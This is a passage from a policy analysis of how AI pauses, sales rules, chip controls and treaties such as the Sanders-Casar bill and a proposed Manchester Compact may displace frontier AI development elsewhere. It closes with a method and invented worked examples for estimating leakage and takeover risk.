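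Something similar happened in Europe. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. That June, more than 150 executives signed a letter warning that the law could drive innovative companies and investors abroad. The Act took effect in stages from 2024, and OpenAI opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich. Mistral, the leading European developer, stayed in Paris and raised €1.7 billion in 2025.

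Some companies kept products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its new models that handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute at the time was about privacy law, not the AI Act. In 2025 Meta also refused to sign the code of practice that helps developers comply with the Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Little frontier training took place in Europe to begin with, and none of this shows that any of it moved elsewhere.

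Companies mostly didn't carry out these threats, but the laws were also fairly easy to obey. A company that would accept a reporting duty might still leave to avoid a two-year ban on training its next model.

### Why rules about sales leak less

The AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices or computers are. A company that moves its training from Paris to Texas still has to comply if it wants European customers.

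Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $200 million a year to follow, moving its training abroad would cost the equivalent of $150 million a year, and the developer earns $2 billion a year in the country with the rule. If the rule covers only training inside the country, the developer saves $50 million a year by moving. If the rule covers sales there, leaving the market saves the developer $200 million a year but loses it $2 billion. Foreign rivals that sell in the country also have to comply, so customers can't avoid the rule by switching to them. A charge on the carbon content of imports reduces leakage in the same way.

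A rule that companies must follow to sell in a state has limited force, because no company will pay more to comply than that market is worth. If a pause would cost a developer $5 billion a year and the market is worth $2 billion a year, the developer would do better to leave the market and keep training. One state can therefore require safety tests of companies that sell there, but it probably can't use such a rule to stop frontier training everywhere. The United States or the European Union could demand more, and they could demand more still if they acted together.

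Sales rules also don't cover dangerous work that involves no sale. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, although several of the accidents in 2026 happened during internal tests. A company could develop a powerful system for its own researchers and never sell it. A developer that releases its weights for free has little European revenue to lose, and Europeans can still download the model from a server elsewhere. A rule about where training takes place covers some of this work, so a government worried about internal accidents may need both kinds of rule.

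### Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

If governments use the same training-compute threshold for their safety rules, developers have less reason to look for the place with the lightest rules. At present, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is above the European Union's threshold for extra safety duties, 10²⁵, but below California's, 10²⁶. Agreeing on one number takes time, and governments may settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept.

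A shared numerical threshold can also go out of date. PauseAI would pause general models that have more than a trillion parameters, take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or are likely to be more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. DeepSeek's V3 was under both numerical limits, with 671 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²⁴ training operations, but it beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. Only the last condition would have applied to it, and PauseAI admits that predicting a model's abilities before training is hard.

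Chip controls can slow developers whose governments refuse to join a pause, but they risk speeding up the growth of an independent chip industry like China's. They can also antagonise the country whose agreement matters most. Because algorithms keep improving, a pause that relied only on chip controls would have to become stricter every year to have the same effect.

Verification lets each government check that others are keeping their promises. PauseAI argues that large training sites are hard to hide because they need special buildings and enormous amounts of power. This is persuasive for the very largest runs, but smaller ones are much easier to hide. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, equivalent to running about 2,000 chips for two months. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is more than 300 times as many. Tracking chip sales would have to work far better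 than it has so far to catch runs of that size.

Inspections could fill part of the gap, but they can expose trade secrets and military work. A government that runs secret AI projects may therefore refuse inspections even if it intends to keep the agreement. Companies that already have outside evaluators would find inspections easier to accept than a military laboratory would.

Countries that join an agreement can also refuse to trade with those that don't. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. That removed much of the profit from staying out, and every country eventually joined. An AI agreement could similarly close its members' markets to models from developers that hadn't passed its tests. Customers would pay more or lose useful products, and the excluded countries could retaliate.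 Joining the Montreal Protocol was also easier than joining an AI agreement would be, because substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals soon became available, while a country that gives up more powerful AI has no obvious substitute.

A government can instead pass a law that takes effect only when enough other governments have joined. Until then, the law gives no advantage to developers outside it, and companies can support restraint without first falling behind competitors. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei as favouring a pause or slowdown if others took part.

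The drawback of such a trigger is that the dangerous work continues until enough governments join. Suppose four governments each have an independent 80% chance of joining by a certain date. A law that waits for all four has a 41% chance of taking effect by then, but one that waits for any three has an 82% chance. The second law can take effect while one country stays out, which is acceptable only if that country can't do much of the work.

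Waiting for enough countries to join also gives the last ones a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after industrial countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Once the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Under a similar rule based on shares of AI computing, the United States could meet a 55% threshold alone, because its data centres have 72% of the world's total. A treaty meant to prevent displacement between the United States and China would have to name both as countries that must ratify.

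### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

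The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw existing models. One trait is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors have said that current models can automate such research. If Reason is right, American developers would have to withdraw products as well as stop training, so many more customers would look for substitutes.

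The bill's wording would block some of the ways those customers could get banned systems. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy one, even internally, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by keeping a model off the market. Nor could an American business legally replace Claude with a downloaded Chinese model that had the same traits. The ban on funding might also stop American investors from paying for development abroad, if courts applied it to foreign projects.

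Under the Sanders-Casar bill, Chinese developers could still serve the rest of the world, and American engineers could look for jobs abroad. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on either. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports a new AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban by one country.

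The sponsors could reduce the risk of displacement by separating the bill's parts. The agency, outside testing and chip controls could begin immediately, because they are useful whatever China does. The longest restrictions on training could depend on a Chinese commitment, and the United States could pause briefly in the meantime to show good faith. This plan would be weaker than the bill if Karnofsky is right about the power of a strong signal, and it would give China's government a say in how long American restraint lasted.

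Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies support it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Casar thinks this narrower bill might attract Republican votes.

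A narrower ban on self-improvement would leave customers with the products they already use, so fewer of them would switch to rivals. But self-improvement is also the work an unrestricted rival could gain most from continuing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with research, according to Reason. If a Chinese developer achieved a similar speed-up while American companies had to do without it, the American lead could disappear quickly. Inspectors would also need to see how researchers use models inside their companies, because counting chips wouldn't reveal this.

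### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

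The proposal gives companies little reason to move elsewhere because it doesn't cap training and, so far, has no penalties. It also does little to directly reduce risky activity. It would instead help by making continued work safer, especially at developers that now disclose and test very little, though they may also be the least likely to follow a voluntary standard. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards for the G20 to discuss. These could become the common thresholds and inspection methods that a stricter agreement would need.

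The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so a compact that every member followed would cover nearly all the developers now near the frontier. But Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is not a member, and neither are Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies rent computing power. An agreement with conditions on chip sales would need the cooperation of all three. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so each government would also have to turn the compact into law.

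*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That will be difficult to get. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, also mentions American reservations, China's ambitions and a very tight timetable.

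Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants countries to agree on common safeguards before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting avoids giving Google a reason to move research from DeepMind's London headquarters to California. But if the talks fail, Britain will have spent a year without new rules. It could avoid some of that delay by requiring safety tests and incident reports from every company that sells advanced AI in Britain. California and the European Union already have similar rules, and the largest developers have stayed in both.

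## Estimating the effect of a proposed intervention

Anyone who proposes a pause or a chip restriction has to estimate its effect before there is anything to observe. Governments routinely do this for spending and regulation. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's official guide to appraising proposals, calls for a central estimate, a range around it, and the values at which the conclusion would change. The same approach works for displacement, although the numbers for AI are much rougher.

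### The procedure

1. Name the activity, the type of risk and the period. "Slowing AI" is too vague to estimate, but an analyst can count training runs above a certain size over the next three years. Accidents, misuse and takeover need separate estimates, because the relative hazard, k, differs between them.
2. Describe the counterfactual, including whatever companies and governments would do anyway. The Green Book calls this "business as usual".
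3. List who could take up the work, and whether chips, staff, money or law would limit them. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential* gives police a similar list of questions, such as whether offenders depend on the crime for income, know other places to commit it, and have the skills to switch to another. A rival with eager customers but no spare chips can't expand much this year.
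4. Choose a comparison case and a range for the leakage rate, L. Models of emissions trading average 27%, the middle case for American chip controls gave 46% to 113%, and factory sales came to about 100%. The best comparison is the one where moving the work is about equally hard, even if the subject is quite different.
5. Set k for the developers most likely to expand, not for the industry as a whole.
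6. Judge how rivals will react, and count each reaction once, as either leakage or spread of restraint, s.
7. Value the delay. Ask who would use the extra time, what they would do with it, and whether the results would reach the developer who builds the most dangerous system.
8. Calculate low, middle and high results, then change one assumption at a time until the sign flips. The UK government calls the value at which a conclusion changes a "switching value".

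The value of a delay depends partly on when it starts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that pauses for about a year and continues its safety research while a rival six months behind keeps racing. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, the leader does best to pause immediately, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If it lasts 36 months, the best time to pause is almost 15 months in, which cuts the chance from 87% to 49%. The model's inputs were chosen to describe a scenario rather than measured.

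All the numbers in the three examples below are invented. The low column combines the assumptions most favourable to the intervention, and the high column combines the least favourable. If the assumptions are unrelated, they are unlikely to all turn out at the same extreme. But they may be related, since a reckless rival might be both the quickest to expand and the most dangerous.

### A one-year pause by one leading company

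Suppose a leading company stops training new models for a year, and the work it gives up would have carried a 1% risk of a catastrophic accident. This kind of risk adds up across developers.

The pause also affects who builds the first superintelligent system. Without it, the company has a 50% chance of being first. The risk of an AI takeover is 10% if the company is first and 15% if a rival is, so the overall risk without the pause is 12.5%.

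| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage rate (L) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Relative hazard (k) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Spread of restraint (s) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.92 | −0.46 | +0.80 |
| Company's chance of being first after pausing | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Takeover risk if the company is first | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Takeover risk if a rival is first | 13% | 14% | 16% |
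| Change in takeover risk, percentage points | −1.6 | +0.9 | +3.2 |

In the middle case, the pause lowers accident risk by about half a point but raises takeover risk by nearly a full point. Someone who takes both dangers seriously should therefore oppose this pause, unless they can improve it.

The accident result would reverse if L rose above 88% or k rose above about 2.2. It would also reverse if the company caught up on more than 46% of the missed work soon after the pause, with no improvement in safety. An advocate therefore needs to ask what happens when the pause ends.

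The takeover result depends on how much safer the rivals become during the year. The middle case assumes their risk falls from 15% to 14%. If it fell below 13%, the pause would reduce takeover risk. The company could help lower the rivals' risk by publishing its safety research, and a government could help by requiring tests before the year is over.

In Gan's model, by contrast, the pause works best if the danger ends once the first country completes its development. If each country remains dangerous until it completes its own development, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. The pause does better in Gan's first case than in the invented example because Gan's paused leader resumes just as the follower catches up, then pulls ahead again with the computing power it has accumulated, while the company in the example usually loses the race. An advocate should find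 out whether the paused developer could still finish first before proposing a pause.

### A researcher who leaves for a rival

Suppose a researcher who makes models more capable resigns in protest and later joins a rival. The first company leaves the post empty for three months, then hires someone 90% as productive. In the two years after the resignation, the replacement does the equivalent of 18.9 months of the researcher's work, so the company loses 5.1 of the 24 months of work the researcher would have done.

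The researcher starts at the rival after three months and works there for the remaining 21. If the rival would otherwise have filled the post with someone 90% as productive, it gains 2.1 months of work. If it created the post for the researcher, it gains all 21 months. The middle case gives each possibility a 50% chance. Both companies recruit from outside frontier AI, and anyone they don't hire stays outside it.

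| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the rival gains, in months | 2.1 | 11.6 | 21 |
| Leakage rate (L) | 41% | 226% | 412% |
| Relative hazard (k) | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Change in risk that adds up, in months of work at the first company | −3.4 | +6.5 | +26.4 |
| Chance of being first that passes to the rival, percentage points | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Takeover risk if the rival is first (10% for the first company) | 8% | 15% | 25% |
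| Change in takeover risk, percentage points | −0.0002 | +0.0025 | +0.015 |

The resignation increases risk in the middle case because the field has gained a researcher. If the replacement had come from a third frontier company, and that company had left the researcher's old post empty, it would have lost about 19 months of work and total risk would have fallen.

These effects are tiny. A company with 1,000 researchers does 6.5 months of one person's work in under five hours. If publicity about the resignation delayed such a company by one day, the delay would outweigh the extra work at the rival. If the rival has a 20% chance of being first, the takeover result would reverse if the researcher persuaded it to take precautions that cut its risk from 15% to 14.98%. Someone deciding whether to resign should therefore think mainly about how other people will respond, rather than about their own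 lost labour.

The signs of the effects reverse if the person who moves is a safety researcher. In the middle case, the first company loses 5.1 months of safety work and the rival gains 11.6, so the move could reduce total risk if the rival acts on the findings.

### A chip restriction that buyers partly evade

Suppose a government bars the sale of 100,000 chips to another country's developers. The developers still get some of the chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Other buyers take some of the rest, and the manufacturer never makes the remainder. Without the restriction, the work done on the 100,000 chips would have carried 100 units of risk.

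The restricted country would have had a 20% chance of building the first superintelligent system, with a 15% risk of takeover if it did. The exporting country would have had an 80% chance, with a 10% risk. The total risk of takeover would have been 11%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred chips that the restricted developers get anyway | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Risk per chip of this less visible work, compared with before | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
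| Share of the other barred chips that go to other buyers | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Risk per chip at those buyers, compared with the restricted developers | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Change in risk that adds up, in units | −64 | −25 | +18 |
| Restricted country's chance of being first | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| Takeover risk if the exporting country is first | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Change in takeover risk, percentage points | −1.7 | −0.4 | +0.7 |

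In the middle case, L is 87%, but risk still falls by a quarter because most of the chips that remain in use go to more careful developers. Risk would rise instead if the other buyers were more than 18% riskier per chip than the restricted developers, or if the restricted developers got more than 81% of the barred chips. Better enforcement would help, but the restriction can reduce risk even with a lot of smuggling if the other buyers are safer.

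The takeover result is more fragile, because extra chips could help the exporting country's developers finish sooner, with less time for safety work. If their takeover risk rose from 10% to just above 10.45%, the restriction would no longer reduce the total. If the developers instead used their larger lead to be more careful, the restriction would reduce the total by more than in the middle case. A government could make this more likely by attaching safety conditions to the chips its own companies buy.

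### Common errors

People who move attract more attention than work that never happens. If a ban stops 40 projects and six resume abroad, L is 15%, even if all six make the news. An analyst should start with a list of the stopped projects and follow each one, because a list of people who moved would miss the other 34.

Another error is to blame an intervention for growth that was already under way. After police closed an outdoor marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some people claimed that the dealing had moved to another drug market. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that the second market was much smaller and sold heroin, and that observers saw none of the marijuana dealers there. If a rival AI company grows after a pause, an analyst should check whether it signed the paused company's customers, rented its chips or hired its staff. A rival that moved up its plans because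 it saw an opening might have done none of these things, but its records should show when the plans changed.

Measuring risk only at the developer that the intervention restrains is also misleading. Gan models a limit on monthly risk that applies to the leading country but not to its rival. The limit lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader mainly near the end of the race, when models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to draw close with equally capable models and weaker safety.

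The people who supply estimates often benefit from them. Cambridge Econometrics' *EU carbon leakage list post-2020* explains that industrial plants with a significant risk of carbon leakage receive special treatment to keep them competitive, so their owners gain from high estimates of that risk. AI developers who want to avoid a rule gain from high estimates of L and k, while campaigners for the rule gain from low ones. One remedy is to check how accurate each party's earlier forecasts were. The UK government tells its analysts to correct for "optimism bias", the tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, by measuring how wrong similar earlier forecasts were.

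Threats to leave are weak evidence of how many people will leave. The UK government warns that when people are asked what they would pay for something with no market price, their answers are often biased or inconsistent. It recommends using such answers only when there is no robust evidence of what people actually do. Similarly, a signed lease or an accepted job offer is better evidence of displacement than a letter to a legislator. Suppose 40 of a company's researchers say they would leave under a new rule. If one in eight of those who said this before a similar rule actually left, the best forecast is that five will leave.

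### Who has to prove what

Even when the estimates range from a fall in risk to a rise, their average can give a reason to support or oppose an intervention. Suppose the low, middle and high cases for the one-year pause have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. On average, accident risk falls by 0.26 percentage points and takeover risk rises by 0.85. Despite the uncertainty, this gives someone worried only about accidents a reason to support the pause and someone worried only about takeover a reason to oppose it.

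It seems fairest to divide the burden of proof according to what each side claims and what it can know. The advocate should show that the intervention would reduce risky activity. An opponent who says the work will move should name the developers who would take it up and show that they have the chips, staff and money, rather than just assert that someone else will do it. Companies hold much of the evidence, such as which customers are considering a switch, so a government can reasonably require them to produce it.

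The burden of proof should also depend on how easily people could reverse a mistake. A company that loses customers during a six-week pause can resume training and try to win them back. If a two-year pause lets a careless rival build the first superintelligent system, the harm may be irreversible, so an advocate of the longer pause needs better evidence. But continuing to train could also cause an irreversible catastrophe, so it shouldn't be the default when the evidence is unclear.

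When it is unclear whether an intervention would raise or lower overall risk, the best response is sometimes a smaller first step. The UK government recommends considering whether a proposal can let decision makers adjust it as they learn more. For example, a government could restrict some training for three months, announce in advance the leakage rate at which it would end the restriction, and extend it only if leakage stays below that rate. However, rivals may need longer than three months to hire staff or get chips, so low leakage at first might not last.

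### What to record before and after

To measure displacement, an analyst needs records of at least three groups. In crime prevention, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, these are the area where police act, the areas where crime might move, and a similar area that the police action doesn't affect. For an AI pause, they would be the paused company, the rivals most likely to gain, and similar developers that the pause doesn't affect.

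The following example measures training activity in arbitrary units. The comparison developers' training activity grew by 20%, so the analyst assumes that the other developers' activity would have grown by 20% too.

| | Before | After | Expected without the pause | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused company | 200 | 120 | 240 | −120 |
| Likely rivals | 100 | 150 | 120 | +30 |
| Comparison developers | 100 | 120 | 120 | 0 |

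The leakage rate is 30/120, or 25%. Without the comparison group, the analyst would have divided the rivals' growth of 50 by the paused company's fall of 80 and reported about 63%.

Crime researchers use a similar measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains in *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. It divides each group's activity by the comparison group's, then divides the change in this ratio for the displacement area by the change for the target area. In this example it is −0.25. A negative value indicates displacement, and a value below −1 means more activity appeared elsewhere than the intervention removed. Like L, the quotient measures activity, not risk.

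*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, which introduced the quotient, stresses that an analyst can attribute displacement to an intervention only if activity fell where the intervention applied. If a company announces a pause but trains as much as before, there is no reduction in training from which to calculate leakage. A rival might still react to the announcement, and an analyst should record any such reaction separately.

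The quotient doesn't come with a margin of error. *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler, 2018) introduced an alternative that does, using only counts from before and after the intervention. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, the margin would probably be wide, but it would still discourage people from treating one rival's good quarter as proof of displacement.

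The comparison group is the hardest part to find in AI, because nearly every frontier developer competes with the others. One option is to use a similar field that the intervention doesn't affect, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells. Another is to compare parts of the same company. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of 1,122 companies by region, because firms that already operate in several places should find it easiest to shift production. A regulator could similarly track how much computing each large AI company uses in each country.

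Analysts can also check whether the rivals best placed to gain do gain the most. *NDC Crime Displacement*, part of an evaluation of a British neighbourhood renewal programme, looked for changes in crime in five 200-metre-wide rings around each area. Analysts could similarly group AI developers by how many months they are behind the paused company. If customers left because of the pause, the closest competitors should gain more than developers a year behind. The groups mustn't be too broad, because an industry-wide total could hide a large gain at one small company.

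These records would cover most of what an analyst needs:

| What to record each month | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training, research and customers, by developer and country | The size of the cut, and L |
| Customers who leave, where they go and their reasons | L through lost sales |
| Chip orders, rented capacity and the dates when contracts end | L through freed or replacement chips |
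| Staff who leave, whether they worked on capabilities or safety, and what they do next | L through hiring, and changes in k |
| Cancelled projects, and whether anyone resumes them | Work that the intervention deterred |
| Tests completed before release, and incidents per 1,000 tests | k |
| Rivals' dated plans for training and release | What they would have done anyway, and s |

Recording should begin well before anyone announces the intervention, because companies may respond to rumours. It should continue long enough to catch slow changes, such as the construction of a data centre. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says most evaluations of crime prevention follow up for less than two years, and that longer follow-up is generally better. For a short AI pause, customers might switch developers within weeks, but new chips or staff could take a year or more to have an effect.

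Companies won't want to publish their plans or customer lists. The outside evaluators who now work inside some of them could collect this information confidentially and publish only the totals. They would need similar access at the developers to which risk is likely to move, including those that have never agreed to a pause. Where a developer refuses, analysts would have to rely on chip sales, public releases and job moves, and report a wider range for the estimated effect.
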